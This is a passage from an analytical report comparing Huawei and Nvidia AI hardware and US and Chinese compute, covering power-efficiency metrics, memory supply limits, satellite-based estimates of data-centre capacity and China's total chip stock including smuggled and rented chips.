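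At Epoch AI's assumed prices ($20,000 for an Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for a B300), Huawei's chip costs 2.5 times as much as Nvidia's for the same peak FP8 performance. At Cunningham's ratio of eight to ten Huawei chips per GB300 GPU, the chips for the 90-day run would cost $1.4 billion to $1.7 billion, four to five times the Nvidia total of about $350 million. The developer can reuse the chips afterwards, so this is not the cost of one model. Matching the peak FP8 performance of one Rubin GPU would take 17.5 of the 950DTs, which would cost $350,000 at the same assumed price.

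## How to measure power efficiency, and when power is the limit

A cluster of weaker chips also needs more electricity. A CloudMatrix 384 draws about 559 kilowatts and a GB200 NVL72 about 145, according to SemiAnalysis estimates reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. Huawei's system therefore uses 3.9 times the power for 1.7 times the peak arithmetic. Its disadvantage in power efficiency ranges from 1.1-fold to almost threefold, depending on how output is measured. How much this matters depends on whether the operator runs out of electricity before chips.

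### Five definitions of efficiency

A chip's data sheet is enough for the simplest measure:

**peak FLOP/s per chip watt = peak throughput ÷ rated power of the chip**

An H100 can do 989 trillion BF16 operations per second at 700 watts, or 1.4 trillion per watt. A GB200 GPU can do 2,500 trillion at 1,200 watts, or 2.1 trillion per watt. These figures exclude the power used by everything around the chip, and they depend heavily on the number format. The Chinese supercomputer LineShine, which took first place in the TOP500 speed ranking in June 2026, uses processors that do 60.3 trillion operations per second at 690 watts, according to Cozma (2026), in *TOP500 at ISC’26*. That is a sixteenth of what the H100 does per watt, but LineShine's figure is for 64-bit operations, which take far more circuitry, so the ratio doesn't show which chip is better designed.

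A wider boundary takes in the servers, network and storage:

**peak FLOP/s per system watt = combined peak throughput ÷ power of the whole system**

A GB200 rack draws about two kilowatts for each 1.2-kilowatt GPU, so efficiency falls from 2.1 trillion operations per second per watt for the chip to 1.24 trillion for the rack. Measuring the whole system also lowers Huawei's efficiency, because it includes the power drawn by thousands of optical transceivers that a chip's rating leaves out. But this measure still assumes that every chip runs at its peak.

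Adding the losses in training and in the building gives the work that a lab gets for its electricity bill:

**useful FLOP per joule = peak throughput × MFU × productive-time share ÷ (IT power × PUE)**

A joule is the energy used by drawing one watt for one second. IT power is the electricity drawn by chips, servers and network equipment. Multiplying it by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data centre's total power to its IT power, gives the power at the meter. Chips waiting for a restart still draw some power, so breakdowns also lower power efficiency. Efficiency is hard to measure because companies rarely publish power, MFU and productive time for the same run.

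Engineers can avoid counting operations by dividing energy by text:

**joules per training token = power at the meter ÷ tokens processed per second**

Energy per token is a useful measure of power efficiency only when comparing runs of the same model. A model with twice the active parameters needs about twice the energy per token on the same hardware, so a lab could lower its energy per token by training a smaller, worse model.

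The last measure takes in the quality of the result:

**energy to a fixed quality = average power at the meter × time until the model reaches a set score**

Suppose a shorter number format cuts the energy per token by 30%, but the model then needs 50% more tokens to reach the same score. The change looks like an improvement in joules per token, yet training uses 5% more energy (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). Only measuring the total energy needed to reach a given score would show the increase. No lab will pay to repeat a frontier run on a second system just to compare energy use, so the available measurements come from small benchmarks.

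### Why a low PUE can go with wasted power

PUE describes how much electricity a data centre uses on cooling and power conversion for each unit that reaches the computers. A data centre that draws 120 megawatts, 100 of which reach the IT equipment, has a PUE of 1.2. That figure stays the same if bad software halves the MFU while the chips go on drawing the same power, or if the owner installs chips that do twice as much training per watt.

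PUE, the site's total power divided by its servers' power, can get worse even when a site saves electricity. *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Raghunath Rajan and colleagues, 2024) points out that the fans inside an air-cooled server count towards the server's power, while the power for liquid cooling mostly counts towards the building's. Suppose servers draw 100 kilowatts, including 10 for their fans, and the building's cooling draws another 25, for a PUE of 1.25. If liquid cooling removes the fans and the building still needs 25 kilowatts, the total falls from 125 to 115 but the PUE rises to 1.28.

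Efficient cooling can therefore be mistaken for efficient computing. Li (2026) describes a visit to Sugon 8000, a cluster of 100,000 Chinese chips in Zhengzhou, in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Staff there said that because the chips are immersed in liquid, almost all the electricity goes to computing rather than cooling. That amounts to a PUE close to 1, which is good, but PUE doesn't measure how much training the chips do with that electricity.

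### Joules per training token

Patel and Nishball estimated how much energy H100 clusters use per training token. They added up the power of the GPUs, CPUs, network and storage, multiplied it by the PUE of a typical rented data centre, and divided by the training speed in Nvidia's benchmarks. With software from December 2024, training GPT-3 took 3.63 joules per token in BF16 and 2.46 in FP8. Llama 3.1 405B, which has 2.3 times as many parameters, took 8.8 joules per token in BF16. At that rate, training on 15 trillion tokens takes about 37 gigawatt-hours, as much as 3,400 American households use in a year.

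We can calculate the power behind these figures from their costs. Patel and Nishball assume $1.42 per GPU-hour and calculate a cost of 54.2 cents per million tokens for GPT-3 in FP8, so each GPU processed about 730 tokens per second. At 2.46 joules per token, that is 1.8 kilowatts per H100. The chip itself is rated at 700 watts, so an estimate based on chip power alone would miss about 60% of the electricity.

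Energy per token depends on software as well as hardware. Over 2024, MFU for training GPT-3 in FP8 on the same 128 H100s rose from 29.5% to 39.5%. If power stayed constant, that cut the energy per token by a quarter. Cluster size had a smaller effect in these tests. Training a 70-billion-parameter Llama in FP8 took about 7% more energy on 2,048 GPUs than on 64.

Combining training speeds for DeepSeek-V3 with more recent power figures gives an estimate for the GB200. InferenceX, a public inference benchmark run by SemiAnalysis, reports tokens per second both per chip and per megawatt. Dividing the first figure by the second implies 1.37 kilowatts for each H100 and 1.87 for each GB200. The same calculation using SemiAnalysis's GB300 test results gives 2.12 kilowatts per chip. The table counts six operations per token for each of DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters.

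| GPU | Useful speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Power (kW) | Useful FLOP per joule (billion) | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 376 | 1.37 | 274 | 0.81 |
| GB200 | 1,048 | 1.87 | 560 | 0.40 |
| GB300 | 1,648 | 2.12 | 777 | 0.29 |

On these numbers, a GB200 uses about half as much energy as an H100 for the same amount of training. The power figures are the least reliable part of this comparison. The 1.37 kilowatts for an H100 is a quarter below the 1.8 kilowatts that Patel and Nishball's results imply. Using their figure for the H100 and leaving the GB200's unchanged would make the GB200 2.7 times as energy-efficient. Ratios from a single source are safer than absolute values, and a GB200 advantage of two to three times is about as precise an estimate as these figures allow.

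### MLPerf Power and the Green500

MLPerf is a set of benchmark tasks from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and MLPerf Power adds energy measurement to them. A training task ends when the model reaches a set score, so the result is the energy used to reach that score. Tschand and colleagues describe 1,841 measurements from 60 systems, ranging from tiny sensors to data-centre clusters. MLCommons (2025) warns against measuring only the AI chips, since memory, storage and networks also use power, at different moments of a job.

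The method is less exact for large clusters than for small machines. An ordinary power meter cannot cover thousands of GPUs, so operators read counters built into the hardware and estimate the power of the network switches. Tschand and colleagues leave cooling for future work. This favours liquid-cooled systems, because the benchmark includes an air-cooled server's fans but leaves out the building's pumps and chillers. Firmus, a company that submitted results, therefore adds a PUE of 1.10 separately. The benchmark's tasks are small. One took 512 GPUs just over two minutes and used 12.7 kilowatt-hours.

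When submitters used 64 times as many chips to fine-tune a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, the task took 93% less time but 3.8 times as much energy. Chip-hours rose about 4.5-fold, so average power per chip must have fallen by about 15%, presumably because chips draw less power while waiting for data. MLCommons attributes the extra energy to communication and lower utilisation. A frontier run would have a smaller penalty because it has far more work to divide among its chips. In Patel and Nishball's test, where the amount of work grew with the cluster, the penalty was only 7%.

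Few companies submit power measurements. In one training round that included Blackwell chips, only Lenovo did, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark*. The article reports that fine-tuning a model on two GPUs used 6.11 gigajoules, or 1,698 kilowatt-hours. Two 1.2-kilowatt chips would take a month to use that much, so the true figure was probably 6.11 megajoules. In June 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced training results from 24 organisations without mentioning any power measurements.

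The Green500 has many more entries but measures a different kind of efficiency. It ranks supercomputers by the 64-bit operations per second they do for each watt while solving a huge system of linear equations. Both speed and power are measured, so the ranking is more reliable than a data sheet. But AI training hardly uses 64-bit arithmetic. Replacing a chip's 64-bit units with 8-bit ones would make it better for training, yet lower the Green500 score of a supercomputer built from such chips.

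### CloudMatrix and Nvidia's rack by several measures

The next table divides what each system offers by its power. The last row uses the training speeds from the previous section (34% MFU for the Ascend 910C and 1,048 trillion operations per second for each GB200). It leaves out PUE and breakdowns.

| For each watt or kilowatt | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
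| Peak BF16 arithmetic (trillion FLOP/s per watt) | 0.54 | 1.24 | 2.3 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s per kilowatt) | 2.2 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Memory capacity (GB per kilowatt) | 88 | 95 | 1.1 |
| Useful training arithmetic (billion FLOP per joule) | 184 | 520 | 2.8 |

Huawei's system does relatively well on memory, as systems with weaker chips tend to. Memory bandwidth often limits text generation, so 1.8 is a better guide than 2.3 for that use. CloudMatrix is about 1.4 times as power-efficient as the GB200 system when measured by bandwidth to other systems, because each of its chips has as fast a scale-out link as a GB200 and it has five times as many chips.

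SemiAnalysis has published other ratios for the same two machines. The article by Patel and colleagues has 2.6 in its subtitle and 2.5 in its text. All the versions use the same computing speeds, 300 petaFLOP/s for CloudMatrix and 180 for the NVL72, so the differences must come from the power estimate. According to the text, CloudMatrix draws 4.1 times as much power as the NVL72, or about 595 kilowatts if the NVL72 draws 145. Dividing 4.1 by the speed ratio of 1.67 gives 2.5. For a ratio of 2.6, CloudMatrix would have to draw about 630 kilowatts. Most likely the subtitle kept an earlier estimate. The subtitle also gives 14 transceivers per chip, while the total in the article works out to 18. None of this changes the conclusion much, but the estimates behind the "2.6 times" figure moved by more than 10%.

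Adjusting for MFU widens the gap to 2.8. Part of that comes from number formats, because Nvidia's chips probably trained in FP8 and Huawei's in BF16. If both systems trained in BF16 at the same MFU, the ratio would return to 2.3. Better software at Huawei would narrow it further. A forum post, *With, I think, a massive grain of salt*, relays Huawei's claim that CloudMatrix reaches 55% MFU in training, which would bring the ratio down to 1.8. That figure deserves little weight next to the 34% the Shenzhen team documented.

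### Nvidia's claim that the measure "can't be gamed"

NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* argues that performance per watt "can't be gamed", because companies have to earn it with real-world results. It says that for inference, GB300 racks deliver up to 25 times the performance per watt of the Hopper generation on DeepSeek V4 Pro, up to 20 times on GLM5.1 and up to 10 times on Kimi K2.6. NVIDIA's *Produce a report comparing accelerator architectures from the top chip makers* (2026) puts the gain between the same two generations at up to 50 times.

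InferenceX data show where such a range comes from. The table gives Blackwell's advantage over the H100 in tokens per second per megawatt. The figures in brackets are the speeds at which each user receives text, in tokens per second. The last row is for a smaller model, gpt-oss 120B, and comes from another SemiAnalysis comparison.

| Model and chip | Slowest replies | Medium | Fastest replies |
|---|---|---|---|
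| DeepSeek-R1, GB200 | 8.3 (54) | 18.7 (77) | 23.2 (100) |
| DeepSeek-R1, GB300 | 7.6 (45) | 16.5 (71) | 23.1 (97) |
| gpt-oss 120B, GB200 | 5.9 (113) | 6.6 (159) | 7.8 (205) |

Faster replies require smaller batches, which reduce the H100's output more than the GB200's. On DeepSeek-R1, going from 54 to 100 tokens per second per user cuts the H100's output by 73% and the GB200's by 25%. People can therefore make the ratio of the GB200's output to the H100's look larger or smaller by choosing which speed to quote.

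The choice of older chip matters even more. In a third SemiAnalysis comparison, at about 100 tokens per second per user, a GB200 produces 32 times as much text as an H100 but only 6.4 times as much as an H200. Both older chips are Hoppers, but eight H200s can hold DeepSeek-R1 in memory in 8-bit form and eight H100s cannot, which probably explains much of the difference.

Many services run prefill and generation on separate chips, and for these set-ups InferenceX counts only the power of the chips that generate text, which makes them look more efficient than they are. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, recalculated the data to include every GPU before comparing Nvidia's newest rack with its predecessors. They also found that the comparison depended on the date of the older result. CoreWeave, a cloud company, had published a chart in which Rubin was 10 times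 as efficient as a GB200 at 150 tokens per second per user, but the GB200 result was from 2025. Against a GB300 with July 2026 software, Rubin's advantage was about twofold up to 100 tokens per second and about fourfold at 200. At 300 it was 5.4-fold, because the GB300 could barely run that fast.

NVIDIA is open about some of this. It writes that any single number is incomplete, and it publishes whole curves of speed against efficiency. It also reports that software raised performance per watt on DeepSeek V4 by up to five times in one month, so a comparison can go out of date in weeks. The underlying measurements may all be honest, and Blackwell leads at every speed in the table. But when the ratio for the same GPU can be 6 or 32, it is easy to pick a favorable one.

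The large ratios don't apply to training. NVIDIA's product page for the GB200 lists 25 times the H100's energy efficiency, but that figure is for inference. For training, the page lists four times the H100's speed with about the same number of GPUs. A GB200 draws about 1.4 times as much power as an H100, so it does about 2.9 times as much training per watt, which is close to the estimates above.

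### When efficiency changes how much a cluster can do

A cluster stops growing when its owner runs out of chips or out of power, whichever happens first:

**training capacity = useful FLOP/s per chip × the smaller of (chips owned) and (power available ÷ power per chip at the meter)**

Suppose an operator owns 50,000 Ascend 910Cs and has a 200-megawatt power supply. At CloudMatrix's power draw per chip and a PUE of 1.2, each chip needs 1.75 kilowatts, so the fleet draws 87 megawatts. It does about 1.3 × 10^19 useful operations per second. Neither another 100 megawatts nor equally fast chips that used half the power would increase that output. The operator is chip-limited, so only more chips, faster chips or better utilisation would help.

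Now take a 100-megawatt site whose owner can buy any number of chips. GB200s need about 2.4 kilowatts each with the same PUE.

| Chip | Chips that 100 MW can run | Useful FLOP/s | Days for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 57,000 | 1.5 × 10^19 | 76 |
| GB200 | 41,000 | 4.3 × 10^19 | 27 |

Because power is this owner's limit, the 2.8-fold difference in efficiency becomes a 2.8-fold difference in training. The Ascend site would need about 280 megawatts to do as much training as the more efficient site.

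Operators limited by power also have reason to waste less of it. NVIDIA estimates that cooling and losses in the racks can leave only about 60% of a site's electricity for useful AI work. It sells software that continually shifts power between GPUs and racks, and says this lets operators run up to 40% more GPUs on the same supply. This is possible because the chips rarely all need full power at once. An operator with spare electricity would gain little from the software.

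Most real fleets fall between the two cases. A company can have more chips than it can power at one site and spare power at another, so a national total may not show local shortages.

### What electricity costs

Even at full price, electricity is a small part of the cost of a cluster. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that owning and running a GB200 costs $1.84 an hour, including the equipment, data centre and power. At 1.87 kilowatts and $56 per megawatt-hour, a price Tom's Hardware reports for some Chinese regions in 2025, electricity accounts for about 10 cents of that, or 6%. At $90.70, the 2022 average for mainland China according to Tom's Hardware, the share would be 9%. For an H100, which Patel and Nishball put at $1.42 an hour, the same two prices would give shares of 7% and 11%.

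A less efficient system uses more electricity, but the added cost is modest. With a PUE of 1.2 and no breakdowns, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 64 gigawatt-hours on GB200s and 182 on CloudMatrix. At $56 per megawatt-hour, the electricity costs $3.6 million on GB200s and $10.2 million on CloudMatrix. The $6.6 million difference is small compared with the $105 million to $210 million that such a run would cost on rented H100s.

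Going without electricity costs a data center's owner far more than buying it. If the 41,000 GB200s in the last example sit idle for a month because the grid connection is late, their owner loses over $50 million in ownership costs, while a month of power for the site costs about $4 million at the Chinese price. The owner can therefore pay several times the normal price for electricity and still save money, as long as the power arrives sooner.

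### Whether China's electricity makes up for inefficient chips

Patel and colleagues argue that China has "no power constraints, just silicon constraints", so Huawei can use a design that wastes power. The supply figures support their argument. *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States. China's plan for 2026 to 2030 adds 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity, more than the European Union has in total, and two-thirds of the growth is due to come from renewable sources.

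Huawei's chips would use very little of China's electricity. If all the roughly 800,000 that Epoch AI thinks Huawei produced in 2025 ran day and night at CloudMatrix's power, they would draw 1.4 gigawatts and use about 12 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 0.12% of China's generation. Chips as efficient as a GB200 would do the same work with about a third of that electricity. For running these chips, China's energy is close to free, though Jensen Huang exaggerated when he treated it as free.

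Future demand looks manageable too. Li reports that Chinese computing centres used about 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 1.6% of national consumption, and that official projections are for around 800 billion by 2030. If the planned new plants ran a quarter of the time on average, they would generate about 3,300 billion kilowatt-hours a year, five times the projected increase.

The location of China's power is a bigger problem than the amount, since much of the cheap wind and solar power is far from the coastal cities. China has 43 ultra-high-voltage lines to carry it, Li writes, and companies are also moving computing closer to the power. In August 2026, two cities in Inner Mongolia signed 13 projects worth $20.3 billion with firms including a ByteDance subsidiary and the chipmaker Cambricon. Li's article sets out to show that China has the advantage, so its judgements need more caution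 than its figures.

But China's electricity makes up only for its chips' higher power use. In the chip-limited example, the operator already had more than twice the power it needed and could not use the rest. China is still short of chips, and using more of them still means more failures, more transceivers and more software work. It can ignore the 2.8-fold gap in useful work per joule, but not the gap in work per chip, which is about fourfold at the same training speeds.

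### Whether power holds back the United States

Yew and Wen report that OpenAI has warned that America cannot keep its lead in AI if an "electron gap" with China persists, and that Elon Musk calls electricity the key constraint on AI growth. Both run or build large clusters and would gain from faster permits, so their statements are weak evidence by themselves. But grid expansion does face long delays. The International Energy Agency estimates that a transmission line in an advanced economy takes four to eight years to build, and waiting times for critical grid components have doubled in three years. Wen Yonggang, a data scientist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, says the United States doesn't make enough transformers and imports some from China.

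Companies' actions are better evidence than their statements. Li cites media reports that Amazon has been developing a data centre in Texas with its own 7.65-gigawatt gas plant. A company would be unlikely to take on a plant that large if it could get a grid connection in time.

Li cites an analysis by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which expects American grid operators to serve only about 28% of more than 1,000 gigawatts of data-centre connection requests. This is better evidence of long queues than of a fixed ceiling on American computing, because 28% is still about 280 gigawatts. All American data centres together used an average of 22 gigawatts in 2024 (about 192 billion kilowatt-hours over the year), and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's reference case for 2030 is an average of 74 gigawatts (649 billion kilowatt-hours). The requests may also count some projects more than once,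 since developers can file in several places for a single project.

The same projection has American data centres using more than three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2024, which would be impossible if power had already stopped their growth. The evidence supports the narrower claim that power delays particular sites, sometimes by years, and makes companies pay for alternatives. Research cited by Li found that local opposition also blocked or delayed projects worth tens of billions of dollars in 2025.

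An American operator that cannot get more power can still do more training by replacing its chips. According to the estimates for DeepSeek-V3, a site full of H100s could do about twice as much training on the same electricity if it switched to GB200s, and 2.8 times as much if it switched to GB300s. Each new generation of Nvidia chips therefore eases the power limit for companies that can buy them, but they have to pay for a whole new cluster.

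## How the United States and China compare by each measure

China can power more AI chips than it has, so its position relative to the United States depends mostly on the chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia will make about four times as many chips as Huawei, with 26 times the total computing power. The gap also differs when measured by memory, chips already installed or the largest single site.

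### What the two companies make in a year

Epoch AI's median estimates of 2026 production are 1.5 million chips for Huawei and 5.9 million for Nvidia, or 880,000 and 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's average Ascend chip therefore counts as about 0.6 H100s, and the average Nvidia chip as 3.9.

Epoch AI worked out Huawei's total from the company's memory supplies, which limit how many chips it can finish. The last two columns of the table show the number of chips multiplied by each chip's specifications.

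| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of its memory | H100e | Memory bandwidth (thousand TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, which Chinese firms can make | 380,000 | 1,200 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 340,000 | 1,380 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 | 960 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 | 320 |
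| Total | 1.5 million | | 880,000 | 3,860 |

Huawei's Ascend 950 counts as half an H100, less than the older 910C's 0.79. Its logic dies are about 40% smaller in area than the 910C's. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC, a Chinese company with a less mature process.

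The total of 1.5 million agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report of Huawei's plans. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals, Huawei's computing power would be only 6% of Nvidia's, up from just under 4%, still leaving a 17-fold gap. The figure for smuggled HBM is the weakest because Epoch AI infers it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung's memory.

These figures compare Nvidia with Huawei, not the United States with China. Nvidia sells chips worldwide, and American firms also use many Google TPUs. Huawei accounts for about four-fifths of the computing power that Chinese chip designers produce.

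### Memory as the limit

Epoch AI expects China's stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026, so it also estimated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone:

1. It takes SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers a month CXMT, China's largest memory maker, devotes to HBM. They rise from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 in 2028.
2. It subtracts defective memory and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip.
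3. It gives Huawei 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% by 2028 as other Chinese chip designers take more. It adds all the HBM from XMC, a much smaller maker.
4. It converts the memory into chips, assuming that each 950DT has 96 gigabytes.

The result for 2026 is the 240,000 chips in the table. A similar calculation for Nvidia assumes the company gets 52% of the world's HBM.

The next table shows how many times larger Nvidia's output is. The two memory figures in the middle column are rough because they come from scaling Epoch AI's ratios for the 240,000 chips up to Huawei's whole output.

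| Measure | Gap with all Huawei chips | Gap with only the chips that use Chinese HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 4 | 25 |
| Memory capacity | about 9 | 73 |
| Memory bandwidth | about 18 | 71 |
| Arithmetic (H100e) | 26 | nearly 200 |

Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and 2.7 times as much arithmetic capacity per gigabyte, so its total arithmetic capacity is nearly 200 times Huawei's. Its total memory bandwidth is only 71 times Huawei's, because Huawei's chips have slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte.

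The estimate of "nearly 200" overstates the gap if China had to rely on its own factories, because it leaves out the 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, whose memory could also come from Chinese makers. With them, Huawei's output would be about 500,000 H100e, and the gap would be about 46-fold in arithmetic and 32-fold in bandwidth. The 950PRs are slow at generating text but usable for pretraining.

SemiAnalysis also says HBM is Huawei's bottleneck. It expected Huawei to be able to make millions of chips in one year and to run short of HBM the next.

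Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM production to grow enough by 2028 that Nvidia will have only 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei. But Nvidia would pair each gigabyte with nine times as much arithmetic, so its lead in arithmetic would shrink only to about 100 times, while its lead in bandwidth would fall further, to 32 times. More Chinese memory will therefore help Huawei more with serving models than with pretraining them. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese makers, which Epoch AI calls implausible, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

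The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes an even larger gap. It writes that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's chip production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, because a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100e, close to what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

### Estimating a site's computing power from its cooling

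A country's biggest sites matter as well as its total chip production. Huawei does not publish how many chips it has at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the number from satellite images and sales data.

They first looked for the buildings likely to hold AI chips. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the north zone have few cooling towers. Modern AI servers use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, so they need far more cooling. Excluding the north zone left four apparently complete buildings in the west and south zones.

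Cottier and Bye used the type, size and number of cooling units on each building to estimate how much heat it could get rid of. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so this also gives an estimate of the computers' power use. The total for the four buildings was 286 megawatts of IT power.

Two images also show signs of use. One appears to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In the other, the fans have coloured "ghosts", which means they were turning. Three of the four buildings seemed to be operating, and Cottier and Bye expected the last to open by December 2026.

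Satellite images don't show which chips are in a building, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling four months before the building opened. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e in total, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e.

The 81,000 H100e correspond to 170 megawatts, not the full 286. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) counts only the three operating buildings and assumes that about 76% of their racks are full, the reported rate for the surrounding district. This works out to 1.5 kilowatts per chip, close to the 1.46 kilowatts per chip of Huawei's CloudMatrix system, so the power and chip estimates are consistent.

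The same approach works reasonably well where outsiders can check it. The owner of Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, Tennessee, disclosed its chip numbers and power in a filing for investors. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) reports that an early satellite image showed enough chillers (121) to support about 200 megawatts, and that the filing gave about 210 megawatts for the first group of chips. Still, Epoch AI has lowered its estimate of the site's total power from 1,246 megawatts to 946. Horinger has no such filing that could be used to correct the estimate.

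### Horinger and Colossus 2

Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Anthropic also uses it. It has about 440,000 Blackwell chips.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 113,000 | 440,000 | 3.9 |
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW | 5.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (thousand TB/s) | about 340 | about 3,500 | 10 |
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 14 |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | 476 | 1,175 | 2.5 |

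Horinger therefore has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing power. Using the ends of Cottier and Bye's interval gives a range of 3% to 13%.

At an MFU of 30%, which Huawei's engineers have reported for a large training run, and with BF16 arithmetic, Horinger could do:

81,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.30 ≈ 2.4 × 10^19 useful operations per second

The Horinger campus would reach 10^26 operations in about 48 days of productive time. If Ascend chips are productive 40% to 75% of the time, as Cunningham estimates, the run would take 64 to 120 days. Horinger is therefore large enough for a training run the size of those for most Claude models released in 2026, provided that Huawei gave the whole site to one job and solved the software and reliability problems of such a large cluster. Cottier and Bye, however, think the campus serves many customers.

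Colossus 2 would need 3.5 days at the same MFU and in the same format. If it used FP8 at the 33% that NVIDIA has measured, it would need 1.6 days and be 30 times as fast as Horinger, because the 910C has no native FP8. (No lab would run a job this way, since the batch would have to be enormous, but the ratio shows how much the format matters.)

A comparison in megawatts alone would hide most of this. If Horinger's 286 megawatts of IT capacity provided as much compute per megawatt as Colossus 2, the site would have 336,000 H100e, four times Epoch AI's estimate. As *Largest AI Data Center* explains, most of Epoch AI's estimates start from a site's power and the efficiency of the chips its owner is likely to use, so a wrong guess about the chips makes the estimate wrong too.

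Power can be a misleading measure of computing capacity within the United States too. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) lists 276,000 H100e on 340 megawatts, or 812 per megawatt, for a neighbouring site with mostly older Nvidia chips. The New Carlisle site that Amazon built for Anthropic has the most power in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), with 1,037 megawatts, but Cottier and Bye name Colossus 2 as the largest by computing power.

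Horinger is about two years behind the largest sites. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site was about 80,000 H100e in August 2024 and has doubled every seven months since. Horinger reached about 80,000 H100e in August 2026. Only two of the other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye examined seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The H100e can be a misleading measure of how efficient chips are for training, as the next building at Horinger shows. Epoch AI expects the building to open in early 2028 with Ascend 950 chips and to add 37,000 H100e on 135 megawatts. That is 274 H100e per megawatt, compared with 476 in the buildings with 910C chips. But the 950 can train in FP8, which the 910C cannot. If the new building used FP8 and the old ones used BF16, the new building would have slightly more peak arithmetic per megawatt.

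### The chips each country can use

China's stock of chips includes many that Huawei did not make. ChinaTalk added up every source it could identify:

| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Rented chips outside China | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
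| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

About 1.8 million of these H100e are in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies a similar total, about 1.9 million at the end of 2025, but with more smuggled chips. It estimates that smuggled chips account for 660,000 H100e, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways. On the export side, it added up alleged cases from indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100e, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get about 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of sellers by the volume each one handled, which gave about 700,000. The result depends heavily on a guess that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade.

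Chinese official figures are of a similar size. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports 788,000 petaFLOP/s at 16-bit precision in June 2025, which equals about 800,000 H100e. A government speech, cited by a reader of ChinaTalk's article, gave 1.59 million petaFLOP/s for the end of the year. If that figure is also for 16-bit precision, it equals 1.6 million H100e. The research firm IDC had projected only 1.04 million petaFLOP/s for the same date, so the official counts may not all include the same things.

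A second ChinaTalk analysis estimated China's chip total from demand. It estimated that Chinese AI services would keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Allowing for quiet hours and spare capacity raises that to about 431,000 H100e, and training needs another 128,000. The analysis then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are working at any moment. Dividing the combined need of 558,000 H100e by 0.20 gives 2.8 million, the same total as the count of supply.

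The two analysts shared their numbers only after they had finished, but the match is still weak evidence because the 20% comes from conversations and other people's estimates. ChinaTalk considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible. The total would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

ChinaTalk estimates that all Chinese training and experiments use about 298 million H100e-hours a year. The estimate starts from the hours DeepSeek disclosed for V3 and adds 50% for possible underreporting. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% MFU, so all of China's training, including failed experiments, would equal about four such runs a year.

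### Rented chips

The largest item in ChinaTalk's count, rented cloud compute, is also the least certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that no rule caps how much computing power Chinese customers can rent, even on Blackwell chips. If cloud companies track the amount, they do not publish it and apparently do not report it to the US government.

Communication delay between China and a foreign data centre would matter if a lab tried to join the site to a cluster at home. It matters little if the whole run takes place at the foreign site, because the engineers only send data and instructions and receive a finished model. The ChinaTalk article argues that this delay probably prevents Chinese companies from using these chips for large training runs, which is unconvincing for that reason. A commenter on the article made the same objection and thought that rules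 on taking Chinese users' data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

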